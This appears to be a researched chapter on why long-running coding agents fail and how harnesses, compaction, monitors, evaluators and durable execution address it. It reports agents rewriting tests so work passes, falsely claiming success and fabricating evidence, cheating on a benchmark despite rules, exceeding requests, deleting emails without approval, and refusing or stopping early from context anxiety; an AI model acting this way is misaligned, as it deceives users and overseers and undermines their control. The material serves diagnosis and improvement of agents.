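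Language models make more mistakes when the record of earlier turns contains their past mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models handled long runs much better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns if the record contained no errors, but past errors still made them worse.

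Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, didn't have this problem. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The researchers suggest this is because training rewards these models for success rather than for producing likely text, and because they start each answer afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing old turns from the text helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

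Written reasoning also let models do more work in one turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six numbers.

Most coding agents now use thinking models, so this form of self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them. But their mistakes also stay in the codebase. If an agent writes a faulty function at step 20 and then five others that rely on it, it is still working from faulty code at step 60, even if it reasons afresh. Coding agents can go wrong in many more ways than a model doing the adding task, but they also have many more chances to recover because they can use tests and error messages. The adding task had neither, and one wrong total counted as failure even if the model later corrected it.

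A larger experiment supports the compounding model as a first approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyzed 10,664 runs of increasing length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically, as *p*^*n* predicts. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff pattern, in which strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. A team that tests an agent only on short runs could miss this failure. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the model did.

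When errors cluster, the error rate per step is a less reliable guide to how many runs succeed. Suppose 100-step runs average one error each, a 1% error rate. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs have none. If they come in bursts of ten, 90% of runs have none, because only about one run in ten has a burst. A harness can also prevent most of the clustered errors by detecting the start of a burst and stopping the run.

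## How does an agent lose its way during a long run?

An agent in a long run often makes a wrong assumption early and builds on it for hours before anything visibly fails. It may also forget instructions, repeat actions that have already failed, or announce success too soon. A harness can shorten the text the model works from, restart the agent with written notes, or have something else check the work. Each of these methods loses information, takes more time or costs more money.

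### A four-hour run that goes wrong

Suppose the company with the invoice software gives a cloud agent the larger task of adding late fees. The software should charge 1% of the pre-tax amount for each month an invoice is overdue, show the fees on a new monthly statement, and make no changes to invoices already sent.

Ten minutes in, the agent opens one invoice from 2022 and sees that its amount field excludes tax. It assumes this is true of every invoice, but the field has included tax since 2024. After an hour and a half, the context window is nearly full, so the harness has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. The model writes that invoice amounts exclude tax, without mentioning that it checked only one invoice. It also leaves out the rule about invoices that have already been sent.

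In the third hour a test fails because a statement comes to €240 more than the customer's balance. The new code has added 20% tax to €1,200 that already included it. The agent rewrites the statement code three times, then changes the test to expect the higher figure. It also adds late fees to invoices that customers have already received. After four hours it reports that everything works and all tests pass. A customer who is a month late on that invoice will pay a €12 fee instead of €10.

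### Early mistakes that stay hidden

Failed runs often go wrong early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the mistake that decided its outcome came at step 7. The first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. It got its first error at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project.

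In 30.7% of the failed runs, the agent's decisive mistake was acting on a false premise it hadn't checked. In another 14.9%, it ignored or forgot a stated requirement. Lack of knowledge accounted for 24.0%. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have all since been replaced, so the percentages may be different now.

The annotators also identified the decisive step in hindsight, which is partly a matter of judgment. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the step more directly in 47 runs by continuing each one many times from different points to find when the chance of success was lost. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, close to the annotators' result. Early steps caused more of the failures in these runs than later ones, whereas the arithmetic of compounding errors treats all steps as equally risky.

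### Drift and widening scope

An agent drifts when it gradually departs from the task it was given. Researchers at Meta measured drift in the company's own use of coding agents by having a language model classify about 42,800 runs from five weeks of normal work (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Wink*). In one run, a developer asked for a code review with a particular tool in its thorough mode, but the agent skipped the tool and read the code itself.

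| Behavior | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck more often, so a newer model doesn't improve on everything. Both models are now out of date. Meta required its classifiers to be right at least 80% of the time when they flagged a run, so up to one in five flags could be a false alarm.

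*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from public projects, dated September 2024 to April 2026. The researchers found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 38.3% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 10.2%, it had gone beyond the request, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question. One developer wanted a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

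Forgetting seems to explain little of this. Tang and colleagues blamed lost context for only 4.3% of the episodes, while in 36.5% the agent had clearly received the instruction and didn't follow it. But most of these sessions were short, with a median of three to five developer messages in the main products. Forgetting probably matters more in runs that last for hours.

Developers objected less often per message over the months. The shares of objections about broken instructions and false reports grew, while the share about faulty code shrank. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the mix of failures in any such study depends on the tasks and systems studied. It advises teams to read their own agents' records before deciding what to measure.

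### Context rot

A model can make worse decisions as its context grows longer or accumulates mistakes, which is known as context rot. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the term for the effect of length, and Heule and Katz use it for the effect of accumulated mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found both effects in their running-total experiment, although thinking models were largely unaffected by their own past mistakes.

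In the invoice run, the agent's context still contains three failed versions of the statement code and their error messages when the agent decides to change the test. It is hard to tell how often context rot causes failures, because a bad decision in the third hour looks the same whether the length of the context caused it or the model would have made it anyway.

### Context anxiety

Some models start to wrap up their work or refuse it as the context window fills. Engineers call this behavior context anxiety. Heule and Katz saw one model refuse work on the grounds that the task seemed too big, and reduced the problem by changing the prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished early as it neared what it took to be its context limit.

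Cognition ran into the same behavior when it rebuilt Devin for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In *The model that learned to worry*, fischerafael reports that the model took shortcuts and ended tasks too soon. It also underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were oddly precise. Cognition solved this by enabling a million-token context window, presumably so that the model would rarely estimate that it was near the limit.

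Kellogg (2025) notes in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that the model also summarized its work aggressively near its context limit and wrote its observations into files. Developers whose harness had its own system for summaries and notes therefore had to redesign it around these habits. Cognition reported that the rebuilt Devin was more than twice as fast and did 12% better on Cognition's in-house tests of junior developers' tasks. Both the product and the model had changed, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from dealing with context anxiety. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic reports how often the behavior occurs.

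### Repeating what has failed

Meta counted a run as a loop if, for example, the agent made the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row. An agent that keeps repairing the wrong thing is harder to spot than one in a loop, because each attempt is different. In the invoice run, the agent rewrites the statement code three times, although the fault lies in its assumption about the amounts.

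Zhao and colleagues looked at what agents did in failed runs after the point from which they never recovered. In 15% of the failed runs the agents mostly repeated the same approach, and in 24% they mostly repaired the wrong problem. These two behaviors accounted for 68% of all the steps wasted after that point. A better agent might still have rescued some of these runs.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, usually within about five steps. Error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

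### Declaring success early

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin of Cursor describes trying to build a web browser with a single agent. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan of a browser engine, then repeatedly told it to keep going. The model lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on difficult details, and kept stopping to announce success when the browser was far from finished.

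The model wrote good code in small pieces, and Lin concluded that the task was too big to hand over whole. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and the harness could use them to build a simple browser that didn't run JavaScript. A complete browser would have taken a single agent far too long, so Cursor switched to many agents.

False reports of success are also common in other records. They appeared in 22.6% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent made up evidence to support its claim, usually starting once the run could no longer be saved.

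Many false reports come from agents that have done most of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of false claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had pushed the code to a new branch instead of the one used by the pull request the user cared about.

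Newer models still report results they haven't checked. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, although it had never run that version of the program. In that part of the study, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. A reviewer can therefore trust an agent's report that work is unfinished more than its report that the work is complete.

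### Satisfying the tests without solving the task

An agent can make a failing test pass without fixing the code, by deleting the test or hard-coding the expected answer. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Cognition co-founder Walden Yan blames training that rewards only passing tests, and names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an early example. In the invoice run, changing the expected total also makes the test pass and leaves the code unfixed, even if the agent thinks the old total is a mistake.

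*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had to leave out some results because of cheating. The study used ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a finished program without its source code and has to write its own version. The rules forbid copying the original or going on the internet, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cheated in most of its runs. The test makes cheating tempting, so that rate is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in a company's codebase.

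### Compaction

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary so that the agent can continue. Most harnesses do this automatically when the context window is 90% to 95% full. *RECAP* (2026) describes a typical version. The harness asks the model to list its progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps. It then keeps only the original task, the summary and the latest action with its result.

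Compaction is fairly rare in ordinary use. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 4.5% of Claude sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions. The difference is probably because Codex had a smaller context window. Sessions with at least one compaction averaged 3.7.

Salle and colleagues found that compaction, in which the harness summarizes the agent's context, did little harm to scores on long benchmark tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness summarized at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to early summaries. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce machine-learning research, it scored 0.38 with the earliest summaries and about 0.60 when the harness waited until at least 260,000 tokens.

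The summaries lost rules much more readily than they lost progress. On ProgramBench, the first summary left out about one of the three rules against cheating, and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt had explicitly asked for constraints. Each new summary is based on the last one, so a lost rule doesn't come back. The average number of rules left out per summary ranged from 0.5 for Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Lost rules don't explain why agents began to cheat, though, because the cheating started before the first summary.

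Salle and colleagues also checked 269 instructions that developers gave in 44 real sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often read its own files to find out what it is building, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

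*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an email agent that had to suggest which messages to delete and wait for approval. After compaction, the agent deleted messages without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the approval rule. When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the share of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13%. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model much weaker than those in today's leading coding agents.

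*RECAP* keeps the original instruction word for word, which would have preserved the invoice company's rule about invoices that had already been sent. This wouldn't protect a rule that a developer added an hour into the run. It also wouldn't have prevented the tax mistake, because the wrong assumption was in the summary, not the instruction.

### Training a model to summarize its own work

Cursor includes summarization in the training of its own coding model, Composer. When the text reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model for a summary, and the model continues from it. At the end of the task, training rewards or penalizes the whole chain, including every summary, so over many tasks the model learns what to keep.

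In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with those produced using a carefully written summarizing prompt. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens instead of more than 5,000, and they halved the loss in performance that compaction caused. They used Cursor's own benchmark and forced a summary after only 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, much sooner than most products would.

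In Cassano and Rush's main example, Composer had to make the 1993 game Doom run on a simulated processor that the user had supplied as a file called vm.js. It succeeded after 170 turns. One of its summaries records that the agent had rewritten how vm.js handles memory, although the user had only said that vm.js would run the game. The summary lists this as useful information, with no warning that the change might be unwelcome. Cassano and Rush don't say whether the final solution kept the change.

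This kind of training can only teach a model to keep information in its summaries if that information affects the reward. If Composer had often failed in training because a summary presented a guess as a fact, it might have learned to write "checked one invoice only". But the training would not teach it to keep a rule that the training tasks never test.

Developers can also train the model to choose when to summarize its work. A fixed limit may trigger a summary in the middle of a subtask, or only after the context has filled up with errors. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the model decides when it has finished a stage of the work and can summarize it. The agents in that study passed fewer tasks when the harness ignored those decisions.

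Using a more expensive model to write the summary doesn't reliably help. Heule and Katz tried it and saw a negligible difference. Switching to a cheaper model is riskier. When Salle and colleagues had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, Opus 4.6 scored about the same as before on PaperBench, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

### Starting again with a written handoff

A context reset ends the agent's run and starts a new agent with an empty context and a written handoff. Anthropic used resets in an early harness for long runs. One agent split the product description into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time and left notes for the next agent. Anthropic found that shortening the history through compaction alone didn't stop Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, but a reset did. Resets also made the harness slower and more complicated, and used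 more tokens.

The fresh agent has only the handoff and the files to work from. In the invoice run, it would have inherited the tax mistake if the handoff had listed "amounts exclude tax" without evidence. Requiring evidence for each claim would have exposed the problem, because the handoff would have shown that this claim was based on one invoice from 2022 and needed checking.

Anthropic gives no figures comparing resets with compaction. The nearest measurement is in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which stopped coding runs partway and had an agent continue from the files, either with or without a summary. The summary raised the success rate by 14.6 percentage points when the run was stopped halfway and by 14.2 when it was stopped three-quarters of the way through, but it made little difference when the run was stopped after a quarter. Even without a summary, agents that continued from the half-finished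 code did much better than agents that started from the original code.

This shows how much an agent would lose in a reset without a handoff. With a good handoff the loss should be smaller, and the two methods may even be nearly the same. The prompt in *RECAP*, for example, describes its summary as a handoff for another agent.

### Notes and context on demand

Lin describes several measures in Cursor's harness for very long runs that were meant to keep agents from drifting. Agents had to rewrite their notes file frequently instead of adding to the end. They summarized automatically at the context limit, and their instructions included reminders to reflect on their work and stay aligned with the task. They were also encouraged to change direction and challenge assumptions at any time. Lin doesn't report how much each measure helped.

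If an agent only adds to its notes file, the file will eventually contain both an old plan and the plan that replaced it. Rewriting the file removes the contradiction, but it can also remove the reason for a decision. In the invoice run, the failed test would have been a good time to rewrite the notes and check whether amounts really exclude tax. But an agent that took the tax assumption as fact might have just copied it into the new notes.

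Another approach is to keep material out of the context until the agent needs it. Cursor saves long command outputs as files, and the agent reads the end first and more if necessary. Cursor also saves as files the descriptions of outside tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other software. Katz reports in *Dynamic context discovery* that this cut total tokens by 46.9% in runs that used such a tool, though the saving varied a lot with the number of tools installed.

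Cursor also lets the agent search the full conversation after a summary. Salle and colleagues tried a similar method in another harness and found no improvement, although in principle it should make compaction harmless. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench even fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent has to suspect that something is missing before it will look for it. The invoice agent could have searched the history and found that it had opened only one invoice, but the summary gave it no reason to search.

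Some harnesses replace old tool results with a placeholder. This takes little compute and did little harm on PaperBench. In the invoice run, it would have deleted the contents of the 2022 invoice, whose date was the best clue that the assumption might be out of date.

### Detecting loops and drift

Meta's Wink has a second model check the run every few steps while the agent keeps working. If the second model detects a loop, drift or repeated tool failures, the harness adds a short correction to the agent's context, such as a reminder of the original task. Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs that needed one correction and 79.1% of those that needed several.

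The effect on developers was much smaller. In a 15-day test with live traffic split in half, engineers stepped in 4.2% less often and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. The recovery rates come from a language model that checked whether the problem had gone away over the next 15 steps, and they include some agents that would have recovered without help. The live test's figures are more reliable because it had a proper comparison group.

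In the invoice run, such a monitor might well have detected three rewrites of the same code and prompted the agent to look for another cause. It would have been much less likely to flag a problem in the tenth minute, when the agent was sensibly reading files. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor that used the steps so far to judge whether a run could no longer be rescued. It caught 18.2% of such cases when given only the task name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It hardly ever gave a warning while there was still time to recover.

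### An outside check before the run may end

Anthropic found that agents praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, so it had a separate agent, the evaluator, judge the work. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. They listed 27 criteria for one stage of building a program for making video games. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would, and failed the stage if the work fell short on any main measure.

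The first evaluators found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic revised the instructions several times before the evaluator was strict enough, and even then it missed bugs in less obvious features. But making a separate evaluator skeptical was easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

In Anthropic's comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness built one whose games could be played, but it cost more than 20 times as much. The harness included a planning agent as well as an evaluator, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

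An evaluator is the remedy most likely to have caught the tax mistake, provided that it had evidence the agent hadn't produced. If someone in accounting had supplied a recent invoice with the correct fee of €10, the program's €12 would have failed the check. An evaluator that only reran the agent's tests would have approved the work. A check after the first feature could also have caught the mistake before the summary and saved most of the four hours.

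Cursor also tried an independent judge while developing its multi-agent system, but removed it because the agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. Lin reports that the lead agent in that version then began to say it had finished too early, among other problems. He blames this on the agent having too many jobs at once.

### What newer models made unnecessary

Each part of a harness makes up for a weakness in the model it was built for. When Anthropic moved to Opus 4.5, which largely lacked Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, it replaced context resets with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into stages. The builder then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124.

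The planning agent and the evaluator were still useful. Without the planning agent, the builder attempted less and produced a simpler program. The evaluator now checked the work only near the end, but still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The evaluator was a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably alone.

When Anthropic first tried to simplify the harness, it removed too much at once. The results got worse, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of the removed parts had mattered. It then removed one part at a time, but its conclusions still rest mainly on one engineer's judgment of a few programs rather than on scores from repeated runs.

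Later models probably need even less support. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work overnight. It is a customer story from the company that sells the model, but it also reports that Cognition's engineers had seen earlier models do very well on a benchmark and then perform badly in real use.

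## What happens when a tool, a machine or a model provider fails?

An agent that works overnight depends on hundreds of tool calls, a remote machine and a model provider, and any of them can fail while nobody is watching. Agents usually notice a failure that comes with an error message, but they are much worse at noticing when a tool returns a wrong or incomplete result without one.

### Errors the agent can see

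Heule and Katz describe how Cursor sorts failed tool calls by cause. This table illustrates Cursor's classes with invented examples from the invoice software.

| Class | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid arguments | The model's request contains a mistake | The agent tries to replace a line that isn't in the file |
| Unexpected environment | The files or the machine differ from what the model's context suggests | The agent opens a file that no longer exists |
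| Provider error | An outside service behind a tool is down | Web search doesn't respond |
| Timeout | The tool takes too long | A search runs through ten years of stored invoices |
| User abort | The developer stops the call | The developer sees that the agent is in the wrong folder |
| Unknown | None of the above | The file reader crashes on an accented file name |

Cursor classifies tool errors and expects some in every class except "unknown". For example, a model will occasionally propose a wrong edit however good the harness is. But the harness should have a class for every way a tool can fail, so Cursor treats an unknown error as a bug in the harness. An alert goes off whenever a tool's rate of unknown errors passes a fixed limit.

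Cursor compares the rate of each expected error with the usual rate for that tool and model, because a fixed limit doesn't work for these errors. A search, for example, may time out because the search tool has a fault, or because the codebase is huge and the model wrote an inefficient query. If a model normally gets 1% of its edits wrong, a rise to 4% sets off an alert, even if another model gets 4% wrong every day.

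Some of these differences come from training. OpenAI's models were trained to edit files with patches, which list the lines to add and remove, while Anthropic's were trained to replace one piece of text with another. Either can use the other's format but makes more mistakes with it, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on.

In one sprint, Cursor cut unexpected tool errors tenfold and made every tool at least 99% reliable, and often 99.9%. The difference matters in a long run. At 99%, an agent that makes 500 tool calls has five failures on average, and fewer than 1% of such runs have none. At 99.9%, it averages one failure every two runs, and 61% of runs have none. The agent can usually correct a failed call, but the error stays in its context and can contribute to context rot.

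Heule and Katz don't say whether those nines include the model's own mistakes, which can be frequent. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* gives an example from Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Models often write shell commands that begin with `cd`, which changes the folder, because millions of scripts in their training data do so. Kiro's shell tool rejects `cd` and has a separate setting for the folder. This mistake alone caused 3.46% of all shell calls to fail, enough to put the tool below two nines. It affected 18% of sessions, and the agent took 2.7 turns on average to recover.

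The tool's description already explained how to use it correctly. Kiro's developers had the harness convert the command into the form the tool accepts and then add a short reminder for the model, instead of repeating the explanation more forcefully. They projected that this would remove nearly all of the failures, but published no measured results.

### Failures without an error message

Kiro's file search had a worse fault. To find all Python files, agents searched for `*.py`, which covers every subfolder in the tools they know from training, but Kiro's search needed `**/*.py`. When the shorter pattern found nothing, the search still reported success, so the agent concluded that the files didn't exist.

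Agents used a wrong pattern in 26.1% of these searches, which affected about 23% of sessions. Each time, they spent about five extra turns recovering, by opening folders one by one or trying other searches. Many of the tasks still succeeded, so a pass rate would not have revealed the fault. Kiro's developers found it by having a language model read thousands of session records. Adding one line to the tool's description reduced the rate of wrong patterns to 0.3%.

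In the invoice example, the same fault could cause a bug as well as waste time. If the search for "due_date" came back empty, the agent might write a new due-date function next to the old one. The new function's tests would pass, but half of the software would still use the old rule.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice such faults. Six models carried out 24 tasks, such as trading shares and booking travel, while the test software interfered with one tool call per run. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so 58.8% of the time. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked.

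An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference, but Kraishan tried it on only one pair of models. None of the six models tested is a leading coding model today. The tasks also lacked the tests and compilers that expose many wrong values in a codebase.

Agents are especially likely to give a false answer when a tool returns incomplete data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. When a tool returned only part of the data or otherwise degraded it, the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agent did so in 15.3% of runs and reported in 78.1% that it had no answer. In one run, an agent received half of the rows and gave their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct total was $48,750.

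The two studies seem to disagree about whether written reasoning helps. Kraishan's reasoning models remarked on fewer problems than ordinary models from the same families, while Kaynar and colleagues found that removing the reasoning raised the rate of false answers by 8.3 percentage points. But Kraishan counted an agent as noticing a problem only if it mentioned the problem, so the results may be compatible.

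Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combined a stronger model with ordinary code that compared the agent's answer with its tool results. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor needed an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run. Its code can catch a number that appears in no tool result. But if a tool returned only half the rows, a correct sum of those rows would pass, because it agrees with the tool's output.

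A check at the tool itself can do better, since the expected number of rows may be available there. When a result looks suspicious, *Outcome Monitors* (2026) attaches a note naming the property the result violates and the tools that could help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that this raised success on a benchmark of faulty tools from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

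### Incomplete machines

The incomplete cloud machines that Ma describes also fail silently, because the agent keeps running without what it needs. Suppose some of the invoice company's tests need a database that the agent's machine can't reach, so the test program skips them. The agent sees that 29 tests passed, 13 were skipped and none failed, and it hands over the code even though the riskiest part, which uses the database, has never run.

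Ma says such gaps mattered less a year earlier, because weaker models couldn't make much use of a full environment. Cursor now wants agents to report a missing password or a blocked network connection, and eventually to repair the environment themselves. Until that works reliably, a team can give a new cloud agent a trivial task first and check that it can build the project, run the whole test suite and open the program.

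### Durable execution

Remote machines also crash, and longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by a crash. Durable execution means recording a program's progress so that it can resume after a crash instead of starting again. Cursor's first cloud agents did this poorly. A single server ran each agent's loop to the end and saved its progress only occasionally. When that server failed, another had to resume the agent from the last save.

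Cursor then moved to Temporal, a commercial platform for durable execution. ZenML's *Building and Operating Agentic AI Coding Products at Scale with Temporal* (2026), which summarizes a talk by a Cursor engineer, describes how a run works. A developer's instruction creates a database record and starts a workflow, the program that runs the agent loop. A server called a worker picks up the next step, such as sending the text to the model. When the step finishes, the system saves its result before anything else happens. Any worker can then take the next step, because no worker holds the only copy of the run's state.

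Suppose the late-fee run has finished 211 steps when the worker on step 212 crashes. Temporal gives step 212 to another worker, which reads the saved results of the earlier steps and continues. The company doesn't pay the model provider again for output it has already saved. If the provider is briefly unavailable, the step fails and Temporal retries it later.

This works because Cursor keeps the agent loop, the machine and the conversation separate. The loop runs on the workers, so it survives if the machine holding the code disappears. Cursor can shut down an idle machine to save money and start a new one when the developer writes again, even months later. The new machine fetches the right branch, and the agent gets its conversation back. Cursor can also save copies of a machine, which helps when some of the work isn't on the branch yet.

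The conversation is stored separately, and the developer's screen reads directly from that storage. If a step failed halfway through a message and restarted, the screen would otherwise show the beginning twice, so each piece of text carries a marker for the step that produced it. When a step restarts, the display goes back to the start of that step.

Updating the harness while agents were running also caused problems. Temporal can rebuild a workflow's state by running its code again and filling in the saved results. If a new version of the code performs the steps in a different order, the saved results no longer match and the workflow fails. Cursor replaced its never-ending workflows with short ones that finish after each task, and its CI now replays real saved workflows against every proposed change.

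Ma reports that cloud agents had often run at about one nine of reliability, and that the move to Temporal alone took them past two. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because ZenML's summary gives 90% as the success rate of the old cloud agents but more than 99% as the success rate of activities, which are single steps. The improvement is probably real, since the old design had an obvious weakness, but its size is uncertain. Replit, another coding-agent company, also adopted Temporal after crashes, memory problems and provider outages, according to Temporal's own case study.

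Reliability in this sense means only that the run continues. If an agent has made a wrong assumption about tax, it will still hold that assumption when it resumes on a new machine.

### Doing the same thing twice

Retrying is safe for reading a file but risky for anything that changes the outside world. After a timeout, the request may have been lost, or the server may have done the work and its answer may have been lost. Durable execution doesn't remove this uncertainty. If a worker sends an email and crashes before recording that it was sent, the next worker will send it again.

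An agent can duplicate an action even when it checks before retrying. In a run from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and its request timed out. The agent checked the account's recent posts, then published the announcement again. The original request was still in progress and took effect after 90 seconds, so the announcement appeared twice. The agent reported that it had completed the task.

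An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Adding a €10 late fee to invoice 1042 is not idempotent, because a retry makes the fee €20, but setting the invoice's March late fee to €10 is. Many programming tasks are already idempotent, such as writing a file with given contents or pushing the same commit to the same branch.

Sending an email can't be reworded in this way, but the sender can attach an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended action. The server stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result without repeating the action. In another run, Opus 5.5 posted to Mastodon with a key that named the release and the platform. It could then retry without checking whether the first attempt had worked, and the post appeared exactly once.

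The idempotency key has to stay the same on every attempt, so a durable system should save it before the first attempt. Otherwise a replacement worker may create a new key, and the server will treat the retry as a new request. The server must also support these keys, and the agent can't add that support to a service that belongs to somebody else.

### When the vendor makes the agent worse

An agent can also get worse without any failure on the customer's side. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes.

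On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the deletion repeated on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost its record of why it had made earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

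On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the company's engineers. When Anthropic later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty change, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6.

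Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with these facts, but customers might also care about changes to the product outside the model, such as lowering the default, which deliberately traded quality for speed. Fortune (2026) reported that the admission would probably add to speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power.

These faults did not affect the API, through which other companies use Claude, so products with their own harness avoided them. Those products have less protection from faults in the servers that run the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that in August and early September 2025, Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced corrupted output and too often selected poorer responses. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's statement that it never lowers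 quality because of demand or server load.

Customers can't easily detect a small decline themselves. If an agent's success rate on a team's test tasks drops from its normal 60% to 57%, the team would need more than 2,000 independent runs before the change and as many after it for the drop to be twice its standard error. Running a few dozen fixed tasks every week can still reveal a large regression, and recording the harness and model versions helps the team find the cause.

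### Outages in 2026

Outages are easier to recognize. On 23 November, errors across Claude's current models lasted 78 minutes and affected both Claude Code and the API, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records a similar outage on 28 April that also blocked log-ins to Claude Code. A harness with durable execution can wait and then continue the run, but without it an hour's outage at midnight can end a run that should have lasted until morning.

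Switching to another model sometimes helps. When the company serving Kimi K3 to GitHub Copilot had problems on 27 August, more than half of the requests to that model failed at the peak, but Copilot's other models kept working (GitHub, 2026, August availability report). However, the new model has to continue from a history that a different model wrote, which may include calls to tools the new model doesn't have. Heule and Katz generally advise against switching during a conversation, so waiting may be better if the outage is short.

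The service that starts the agents can fail as well. On 9 April, GitHub applied a usage limit meant only for individual installations to all Copilot customers. GitHub (2026) reported that about 84% of requests for new agent sessions were delayed, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds.

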